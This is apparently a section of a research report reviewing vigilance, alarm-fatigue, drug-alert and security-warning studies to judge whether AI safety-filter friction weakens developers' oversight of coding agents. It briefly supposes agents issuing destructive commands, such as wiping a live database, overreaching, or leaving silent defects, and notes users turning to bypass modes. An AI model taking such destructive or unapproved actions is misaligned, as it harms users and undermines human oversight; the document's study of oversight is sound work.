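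*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of whether loss of executive control explains the decline in vigilance over time. In the study, 589 people spent 33 minutes judging the direction of arrows while also watching for an arrow that was slightly out of line. Executive control, measured by how well people ignored misleading arrows nearby, declined along with vigilance. The correlations were fairly small, so weakening control can explain only part of the decline in vigilance.

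Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings, and the evidence on complexity supports them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they still missed many signals. So it is hard to say whether the variety would keep someone supervising several agents alert or overwhelm them.

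The underload prediction is the hardest to reconcile with the crowding-out claim, and it has some direct support. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, people watched a clock-like device and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and reacted more slowly over time. When the experimenter interrupted them for 30 seconds every five minutes, both declines were much smaller.

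But a person watching a clock has nothing to remember, so they can look away for 30 seconds and judge the next tick just as well. The developer has to keep track of the agent's work, and a blocked request also gives her a new problem to solve. A fallback label that takes two seconds to read might well break the monotony with almost no disruption. Spending ten minutes rewriting a request is much less likely to help, and research on security messages that interrupt a task gives a better idea of how disruptive it is.

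### When problems are rare

One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people begin a watch expecting more signals than actually appear. As they see few, they lower their expectations and report signals less often. Klein and Feltmate note that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account. It implies that people can miss more problems because problems are rare, even when they aren't tired.

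Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments vanish quickly, while an image in a screening task stays until the viewer moves on. A command waiting for approval also stays, so visual search is closer to approving commands than Mackworth's clock is.

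*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true effect may be smaller because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, which can happen when journals prefer striking findings. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

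Experts also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was an experiment, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so the experiment can't show that rarity caused the whole difference in missed cancers. But the radiologists missed more in the clinic even though they presumably had more reason to try hard there, where they believed the patients were real.

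Detection can be far lower for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. For most developers, a command that wipes a live database is probably in the rarer group. If they already catch few such commands, there is less scrutiny for friction to reduce.

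Feedback strengthens the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by nearly one standard deviation more when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which reinforces the habit of reporting nothing. Developers get similar feedback when they approve a command and the work carries on normally. But participants in an experiment also learn about each miss, while a developer who approves a silent defect sees the tests pass and takes it as confirmation that she was right.

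Approval prompts affect how rare problems are among the things a user checks. If two of 200 prompts concern harmful commands, removing 100 harmless prompts raises the share of harmful ones from 1% to 2%. This would probably change little, because Caruso and colleagues estimate that the criterion shifts by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of prevalence. A company would need to raise the share to around 20% to shift the criterion by a full standard deviation. This is a rough extrapolation, and results from the illegal-items game suggest that small changes could matter more when problems are extremely rare. Blocked requests don't change the share of harmful actions among those the developer reviews, so the low-prevalence effect gives no reason to think they make her a worse reviewer, unless she concludes from the filter's mistakes that warnings are usually wrong.

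Researchers have found it hard to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), detection increased only when they placed short bursts of frequent targets with feedback among the ordinary trials, and this also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did help, so the evidence on whether slowing people down makes them more careful is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) proposes inserting known targets among the real cases. A company could imitate this by occasionally showing users a fake dangerous command, but each fake would add to the prompts they have to deal with.

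### Is there a single attention budget?

The simplest version of the crowding-out claim is that attention is limited, so the attention a developer gives to the safety filter is no longer available for overseeing the agent. Psychologists have tested a similar idea about self-control, called ego depletion. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual design. One group does a task that requires self-control and another does an easier version. Everyone then does a second, different task. If self-control runs on a limited supply, the first group should do worse on the second task.

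For years, this effect appeared to be real. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their review of published studies had found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Another team then corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, and the estimate dropped to nearly zero.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis later led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. As Drummond and Philipp (2017) describe in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, participants did an easy or a difficult task involving the letter "e" and then a test of how quickly they could respond despite conflicting information. The effect of the first task's difficulty on the later test was trivial and not significantly different from zero. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports another failure to find the effect, in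 the replication project Many Labs 3. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published another multi-laboratory test in 2021, which also failed to confirm it.

Defenders of the theory argue that these experiments didn't tire people enough. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that participants in the original version worked on a hard-to-read page and first got used to crossing out every "e", then had to resist the habit. The 23 laboratories kept the complicated rules but left out the habit-forming stage and the hard-to-read page. Englert and Bertrams consider the Vohs test inconclusive too. The objection is reasonable, but if the effect appears only with exactly the right task, it is a poor basis for predicting how a blocked request affects a developer.

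In *Does Depleting Self-Control Result in Poorer Vigilance Performance?*, Satterfield, Harwood and colleagues (2019) tried to deplete some participants' self-control before a vigilance task. Luna and colleagues report that these participants did no worse over time than the others. In *Individual Differences in Self-Control and Cognitive Resource Depletion During Sustained Attention*, Harwood found signs that even two tests of sustained attention draw on separate resources, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single shared resource.

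These results are evidence against the idea that tasks draw on a shared reserve of attention, so that one task leaves less for the next. People can still attend to only a limited amount at once, as Mackworth's participants showed when they watched the clock while waiting for the telephone. Four of the five ways friction could reduce scrutiny don't depend on a shared reserve. Lost time, interruption, habituation and switching safeguards off can all reduce checking by a developer who isn't tired.

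The failed replications weaken the case that brief friction reduces oversight by causing fatigue. They give little reason to expect that a few minutes of dealing with a filter will leave the developer mentally drained when she returns to the agent's code. They don't rule out tiredness after a whole day of such work, which a short laboratory task can't reproduce.

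## Hospital alarms and drug alerts

Nurses in intensive care hear alarms throughout shifts of 8 to 12 hours, and most of those alarms need no action. Studies of these nurses can show how a whole day of false signals affects people, which laboratory sessions are too short to do. These studies also bear mainly on whether friction takes attention away from scrutiny. But because true and false alarms come from the same machine, a nurse is more like a developer facing approval prompts than one whose request a filter has blocked.

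Alarm fatigue became a public issue in the United States in 2010, after a patient died at a prestigious hospital. Alarms had sounded several times for the patient's low heart rate, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The term "alarm fatigue" is loosely defined. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no full definition. Their own working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitisation, which could each have a different remedy. They counted 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, 16 of them questionnaires. A nurse who feels worn down by alarms may still reach the right patient quickly, so response times are better evidence about safety than questionnaires.

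### Why monitors sound so often

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013, a total of 2,558,760. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

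Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 5,725 of these, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Some of the false alarms came from poor software. Movements such as brushing teeth can look like a lethal heart rhythm on most of the monitor's leads, its separate views of the heart's electrical activity. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven leads showed a heartbeat, but the software didn't use all of them.

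Monitor settings caused other alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130, and nobody adjusted the limit. The resulting alarms, together with repeated alerts about an irregular rhythm that staff already knew about, averaged 211 an hour for six days.

Even a true alarm may need no action. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the problem. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would eliminate 93% of these alarms but delay help in all 12 emergencies. Anthropic accepts a similar trade-off when it sets its classifiers to flag some harmless requests.

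Monitors can also keep producing alarms after the reason for them is gone. The most common alarms at the San Francisco hospital, nearly 855,000 of them, were for extra heartbeats that doctors used to treat with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found more deaths among patients given such drugs than among those given a placebo. The hospital had silenced these alarms, but its monitors were still producing them 24 years after the trial was published.

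### Do false alarms slow nurses down?

In a 2015 paper, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video to study monitor alarms at a children's hospital. They observed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which monitors produced 5,070 alarms. Some of the children were on an ordinary ward, and others were in intensive care on ventilators or drugs to support the heart. The researchers called an alarm actionable if it correctly identified the child's condition and warranted treatment or a consultation. They found that 87.1% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99.0% of those on the ward were not actionable.

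The team timed responses to alarms that began when no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same child had produced in the previous two hours: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80. Nurses responded more slowly at each higher level, both in intensive care (p < 0.001) and on the ward (p = 0.009). The statistical test accounted for some nurses being generally slower than others.

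Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could workload, and the researchers left it to later studies to separate the two. A nurse may be busy with one patient while another's monitor keeps sounding. She may also have found a loose sensor on a restless toddler three times already, which gives her good reason to think the fourth alarm has the same cause. She would then respond more slowly without being tired or inattentive.

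Bonafide's team followed up with a larger study in 2017, which adjusted for several such factors. It covered 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The children's monitors produced 11,745 alarms, and only 50 were actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response times this time. Other factors made a large difference:

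| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal arrhythmia alarm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with more than two | 10.6 |
| Less than a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Child in the complex care service | 5.3 | Other children | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm did | 10.7 |
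| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

Although ten minutes is a long time to leave an alarm, nurses responded to the actionable ones in under a minute on average. Bonafide took this as a sign that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. The average covers only 50 actionable alarms, however, and could include a few dangerous delays. Nurses could hardly have responded to every alarm immediately, because the monitors produced about 21 per child per hour. A nurse with three patients who spent a minute on each alarm would have needed about 64 minutes in every hour.

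A recent run of false alarms, the closest equivalent to the developer's ten minutes with the filter, had no detectable effect on nurses' response times once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Response times did increase slightly with each hour of a shift, which is consistent with ordinary tiredness. Nurses in their first year responded about twice as fast as the others. The more experienced nurses may be slower because they have learned over months or years that most alarms are false. If so, another two hours of false alarms would add little, which might explain the lack of a detectable effect.

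Nurses may also keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider most serious, even when alarms are frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. The median rose by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour for low-severity alarms, and for every 128 for high-severity alarms. At those rates, 250 more alarms an hour, roughly the difference between five in the morning and a busy afternoon, would add about 52 seconds for a low-severity alarm but only two seconds for a high-severity one. However, a nurse can confirm an alarm without examining the patient properly, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true.

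### Drug alerts: overload or desensitisation?

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. The software often lacks information that the doctor has, such as a patient's history of taking a flagged combination safely for years, and it may repeat the same warning at each renewal.

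Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used such alerts to compare two explanations of alert fatigue. If clinicians are overloaded with information, they should accept fewer alerts as the number of alerts and the complexity of their work increase. If they are desensitised, they should respond well to a new alert and then gradually stop noticing it. A clinic could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, but to address desensitisation it would need to retire old alerts or change how they look.

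The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. The records contained about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. Around a third of the drug alerts and a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year.

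Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. If additional reminders cause the drop in acceptance, adding them can reduce the total number accepted. For example, a doctor who accepts 20% of three reminders per visit accepts 0.6 on average. With four reminders, she would accept 14%, or 0.56 on average, and with five, 9.8%, or 0.49.

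Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation to the six newly introduced reminders they followed. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a drop, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the researchers also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

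The case for overload is also weaker than it first appears. Clinicians rejected 87.9% of a reminder's repeats when they had rejected it before, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. A doctor who decides in March that a patient doesn't need a test will probably decide the same in June, even if she is well rested. The study also compared different clinicians instead of changing the number of alerts for the same ones. It didn't measure time pressure during a visit, and a yearly total of patients is a poor measure of how rushed a doctor was on a particular afternoon.

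Confidence seems to matter as well. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may defer to the software more readily because they have less training in pharmacology. A similar explanation could apply to newer nurses, who responded faster to bedside alarms.

In the same data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, with an acceptance rate 91% higher for each additional drug alert. Those who received more reminders also accepted more drug alerts, though from a base of less than 1%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if one kind of alert crowded out attention to the other. But both relationships became clear only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and something they didn't measure may be responsible. For example, patients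 who take many drugs could both trigger more drug alerts and give doctors more reason to accept reminders.

### When ignoring an alert is right

A 2006 systematic review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues cite, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Clinicians in the two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of more than four million alerts.

Override rates like these don't show whether clinicians are careless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts point to a real danger. A doctor who judges every alert correctly overrides 950. A doctor who overrides 95% at random, without reading any, also overrides 950, but on average heeds only two or three of the 50 that matter. A high approval rate among developers using a coding agent would be just as ambiguous.

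Someone has to examine the overrides to tell the two doctors apart. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers chose the 62 providers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, then assessed eight overrides from each. They judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

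Providers at these practices accepted 40% of the alerts overall, compared with less than 1% of drug alerts in New York. The Harvard practices had screened their alerts to reduce unimportant ones, which may explain much of the difference. The comparison is rough because the patients, clinicians and software also differed.

Some clinicians don't find bad alerts tiring, because they have stopped relying on them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician said staff didn't rely on the ineffective alerts in their record system, "so there's no fatigue involved there". This clinician may have plenty of attention left for patients, but the hospital still loses whatever protection the alerts were supposed to provide. Drew and colleagues report that some clinicians also silence alarms at a central station without checking the patient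 or disable them permanently, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned of deaths from silenced alarms.

### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

If false alarms use up attention, removing them should improve responses to the alarms that remain. This is hard to measure because removing bad alerts can improve the response figures even if nobody changes their behaviour.

Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists becoming more attentive. For example, if they had received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70, removing 500 that they always overrode would leave 70 accepted out of 500, an override rate of 86%. To show that they had become more attentive, a study would have to compare their responses to the same kinds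 of alert before and after the change.

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit. Staff disabled ten kinds of alarm, and the number recorded fell from 64,500 to 49,319, but this wasn't enough to improve alarm fatigue among the nurses. Only 24 nurses completed both surveys, so the pilot could easily have missed a small improvement. A cut of about a quarter might also be too small for a nurse to notice when most of the remaining alarms are false. Drew and colleagues expected that silencing a whole category of rhythm alarm that never needs treatment would spare their hospital more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

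Responses can also improve through training or reminders. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the hospital introduced a manual on managing them and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs and acting on the cause or informing a doctor. This measure is closer to scrutiny than the time taken to confirm an alarm, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes on the unit caused the improvement.

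In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, response times fell by 15% to 23% among nurses who used a simple reminder of their alarm training, but did not improve in the comparison group. If a reminder can speed nurses up this much, their earlier slowness wasn't entirely due to a lack of available attention. The alerting hypothesis predicts this kind of improvement, but the reminder directed nurses to the alarms themselves, whereas a blocked request doesn't direct users to an agent's work.

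The newest reviews don't settle whether reducing alarms helps patients. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) included 13 publications. One was an earlier review that reported fewer false alarms, faster responses and less alarm fatigue after hospitals introduced "intelligent" alarm systems, but Ong and colleagues found little direct evidence of safer care. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* covered nine studies from 2021 to 2025, including quality improvement projects, surveys and interviews. Such studies can show that a unit became quieter or that nurses prefer it, but they are poorly suited to measuring rare harms. Drew and colleagues recorded only 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests among 461 patients in a month, so a unit would need years of data to detect a modest reduction in arrests that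 staff reached too late.

### Prompts, pauses and blocked requests

Approval prompts are the closest equivalent to hospital alarms. The developer gets a prompt for harmless and dangerous commands alike, so after hundreds of harmless ones in a row, she has reason to expect another. The hospital evidence suggests that she might still respond well to dangerous commands if she can recognise them quickly. A lethal arrhythmia has its own alarm, which helped nurses recognise it, but the prompt to rebuild the developer's test database had nothing to mark it as dangerous.

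Blocked requests are different. If the filter keeps flagging the developer's login code by mistake, she learns to distrust the filter, but that gives her no reason to check the agent's code less carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite research suggesting that frequent false alarms can impair other tasks by dividing people's attention, which would support crowding out. But their own comparison of drug alerts and reminders was evidence against it.

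The pauses in GPT-6 Astra fall in between, because a pause can look the same to the user whether it comes from a mistaken suspicion or a real overreach. A user who has dismissed ten mistaken pauses is in much the same position as a nurse whose patient is a restless toddler who keeps setting off false alarms.

Nurses also face alarms far more often than AI users face fallbacks. The children in Philadelphia averaged 21 alarms an hour each, while more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions at launch had no fallback. If that many alarms had no clear short-term effect on nurses' response times, an occasional fallback is unlikely to have a large effect through habituation. Security researchers and virologists are blocked far more often than the average user, but probably still far less often than a nurse hears an alarm.

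Response times also don't show whether nurses noticed problems that set off no alarm, such as a patient who deteriorates while every reading stays within its limits. A silent defect in an agent's code is the same kind of problem. To test crowding out, researchers would need to find out whether nurses on noisy shifts are slower to notice patients like this.

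## Browser warnings and security messages that interrupt work

Nurses who hear more alarms often have more work as well, so hospital studies struggle to tell the two effects apart. Security researchers can separate them by randomly choosing who clicks through a run of routine notices before seeing a warning, or who gets a warning while busy with something else. These experiments come closest to testing the second part of the crowding-out claim, because they can show whether dealing with one thing makes people respond less carefully to another. However, they measure how people respond to messages, not how well they check an agent's work.

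### Habituation to a repeated warning

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used a brain scanner and an eye-tracking camera to study 15 people's attention to warnings for about half an hour a day over a five-day working week. Participants saw each of 40 different warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest kept changing, for example by turning red, jiggling or zooming in.

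The participants looked less closely each time a warning came back. Their eyes paused on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within each day, the average fell by about 0.75 between the first and fourth showing of a warning, then recovered about half of that drop by the next day. The changing warnings held attention better but didn't improve the overnight recovery. In an earlier brain-scanning study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply by the second exposure.

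A person who recognises a warning can respond correctly after a glance, so looking less doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. Vance's team ran a second experiment to measure decisions. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones, using a store that the researchers secretly ran. The students saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

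The share of risky apps that students rejected fell from 87% to 55% when the warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% when they kept changing. Both groups did somewhat better after a break of a day or more, which fits the partial recovery in the scanner.

Habituation to the warning's appearance probably explains most of the 21-percentage-point gap between the two groups at the end. Nothing bad happened to students in either group who installed a risky app, so they may have reasonably concluded that the warnings didn't matter, but this can't explain the difference between the groups. The smaller drop among students with changing warnings could have come from habituation, the lack of consequences or boredom with the task.

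Approval prompts are much like the unchanging warnings. The developer sees the same box each time, but the command inside it changes, and she needs to read the command. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked through a dialog repeatedly until its contents changed, and only 14% immediately noticed the change. A developer who is this habituated could easily approve the command that wipes her live database. But her habituation would then come from earlier approval prompts. The filter could be at fault only if habituation spread from one kind of message to another.

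### From routine notices to security warnings

Böhme and Köpsell (2010) suspected that the habit of accepting without reading spreads from one kind of dialog to another. For *Trained to accept?*, they showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in 12 versions that differed in wording and presentation. Users were less likely to consent when the request was polite or when the button text made clear that they had a choice. They were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog looked like an end-user licence agreement, the long terms that people click past when they install software. The researchers looked at how long users took and whether they opened the online help to separate considered answers from automatic ones.

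Böhme and Köpsell concluded that licence agreements had probably trained people to accept. Their experiment was very large and involved real users making a real decision. But the researchers varied the dialog, not the number of licence agreements each person had seen before. Users might also have accepted the familiar-looking version because they judged that familiar terms carry little risk.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, varied how many notices people saw before a security message. They asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animations, with ten seconds for each picture and a bonus that appeared to shrink with every mistake. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a notice that showed their score. Half of them saw the security message after the first picture, before any notices, and the other half saw it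 after 14 notices. Participants believed that the websites they were visiting had triggered the message.

Each participant saw only one of four browser messages, which differed in how much they looked like the score notice, or a picture of a yellow duck. The odds in the paper's statistical model imply these shares of people who clicked through:

| Browser message | Looks like the score notice? | No earlier notices | After 14 notices |
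|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Very similar | 25% | 46% |
| Install an add-on | Similar | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Different | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Different | 13% | 8% |

The increase for the location request is fairly convincing. The increase for the add-on is borderline, and the decrease for the spreadsheet could easily be due to chance, since only about 60 people saw each message at each point.

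The duck tested for fatigue. If 14 notices had tired people out, they should have been slower to respond to the duck as well, but neither their reaction times nor their mouse movements changed reliably. This agrees with the failed replications of ego depletion. But the Batman task took only about five minutes, so it can't rule out fatigue over a working day. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the pictures or got faster at clicking.

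This is the clearest evidence that handling one kind of message can change how people respond to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same title, reports three more experiments, two in the field and one in a brain scanner. It concludes that habituation may spread even when people can consciously tell a warning from an ordinary notification. Making the warning look different from notifications, or require a different response, reduces the spread.

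By that account, a blocked request should have little effect on how carefully the developer responds to approval prompts, because rewriting a blocked message is unlike deciding whether to allow a command. A fallback notice that she can dismiss with a click is more like an approval prompt, especially if it looks like one. But participants in the Batman task dismissed 14 notices within minutes, and most users see fallback notices far less often. Approval prompts for harmless commands are more frequent and more similar to a prompt for a dangerous one, so they are much more likely to make her respond less carefully.

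### Warnings that arrive in the middle of a task

A message can also fail the first time someone sees it if it arrives while they are busy with something else. People do worse when they attempt two tasks at once, even simple ones, an effect psychologists call dual-task interference. One explanation is that both tasks share a limited mental capacity. Another is that some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other has to wait. Neither explanation requires the mental reserve that ego depletion assumed.

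Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, tested this with 24 people in a brain scanner. After learning which browser permissions were malicious, the participants had to accept or reject a series of permission warnings. In one condition they answered each warning while remembering a seven-digit code, in another just after picking the code out of a list, and in a third with no code to remember.

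Participants responded incorrectly to 22.9% of warnings while holding the code in mind, 8.8% just after the code task and 7.4% when there was no code. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. When warnings overlapped with the code task, activity also fell in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region involved in recalling facts. People whose activity there fell further tended to have a larger increase in mistakes.

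The second experiment used a message that Google's Chrome browser displayed when it detected unwanted software, offering to remove it. Google's engineers helped the researchers choose when to show it. The 856 participants thought they were helping to build an archive of online videos. They watched a 30-second video, wrote a summary and copied a confirmation code to another page to get paid. The message appeared at one of nine moments:

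| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| When moving to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74% |
| While typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

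On average, people ignored the message 36% of the time at the five quieter moments and 80% of the time at the four busy ones. People who responded at the quieter moments also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which suggests that they were considering the message. Indiana University's *Fear as a complex emotion* (2025) reports that "up to 87%" of crucial security notifications go unheeded. That figure matches the rate at the worst of these nine moments and is not an average.

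Jenkins and colleagues counted people as ignoring the message only if they clicked neither of its buttons. They counted a quick click on "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot had dismissed the message on the reasonable suspicion that it was malware. An agent's approval request is harder to ignore because the agent does nothing until the user answers. The greater danger is that the user answers carelessly, so the scanner experiment, in which people had to accept or reject each warning, is more relevant to agents. Williams found a similar problem in an exploratory study, where people were more likely to accept fake software-update messages when the messages interrupted a demanding memory task.

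Whether this applies to the developer depends on what else is happening while she deals with the filter. With a single agent, a blocked request usually stops the work, so no approval prompt can arrive until she has finished rewriting it. She is then like the people who answered a warning just after the code task, who did almost as well as people with no code to remember. If she runs several agents, one may send an approval prompt while she is rewriting a request to another. An automatic fallback can cause the same overlap, because the substitute model keeps working while she reads the notice and wonders what triggered it.

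Suppose she answers 100 prompts in a day and ten of them arrive while she is busy with the filter. At the error rates from the scanner, she would answer about ten of the 100 wrongly instead of about nine. Being busy makes an error on a given prompt much more likely, but many prompts would have to arrive while she is busy to change her overall detection rate much.

The quick recovery after the code task counts against the crowding-out claim, but it may not carry over to real work. People can forget a seven-digit code as soon as they have used it, whereas a developer may keep thinking about why the filter flagged her and also has to remember what the agent was doing before the block. Jenkins and colleagues cite earlier research in which interruptions made people slower, more stressed and less productive at the task they had been doing. That research is more relevant if a filter notice arrives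 while she is reading the agent's code, because the review is the task being interrupted. However, a slower review doesn't necessarily mean that she misses more errors.

Better timing would be a simple remedy for some of these overlaps. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, software companies weren't timing their warnings to avoid them when the research came out. An agent's prompt could wait until the user has stopped typing, though this would leave the agent idle a little longer. A notice that the system has fallen back to another model is harder to delay, because the user needs to know which model wrote the answer she is reading.

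### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) offer a broader explanation for why one security measure might weaken another. They argue that employees follow security practices up to a certain point, after which their compliance declines. Because this limits how well security measures can work, they argue that organisations should manage employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget. They suggest that an organisation that understands this can save employees' effort for the measures that matter most.

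*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on this work, adds that the burden employees perceive matters more than the measurable burden, and that the perceived burden adds up across tasks. It includes mental effort, delay, and having to restart interrupted work. The slides list long-term responses such as refusing to carry a company laptop or leaving the organisation.

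Applied to agents, the theory makes a stronger prediction than habituation does. Suppose the developer will tolerate an hour of security chores a week. If the filter takes up 50 minutes, she has ten minutes of patience left for approval prompts, even if the two have little in common. And if patience depends on perceived burden rather than time, three minutes on an obviously mistaken block could use up more of it than ten minutes checking a command that really might be dangerous. She might then approve everything or turn to the broad allow-rules and bypass modes that some Codex users adopted.

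The evidence for a shared budget is thin. Beautement and colleagues based the idea on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis by the same research group, drew on interviews with 126 employees and again found that they saw a conflict between security and productive work. Such interviews are good evidence that people break rules that get in their way, but they can't show that the effort of following one rule makes people break another. An employee who encrypts her files but shares her password may find encryption easy and separate passwords inconvenient. People also report their own security behaviour inaccurately, which is why Vance and colleagues recorded what participants in the Batman task did instead of asking them.

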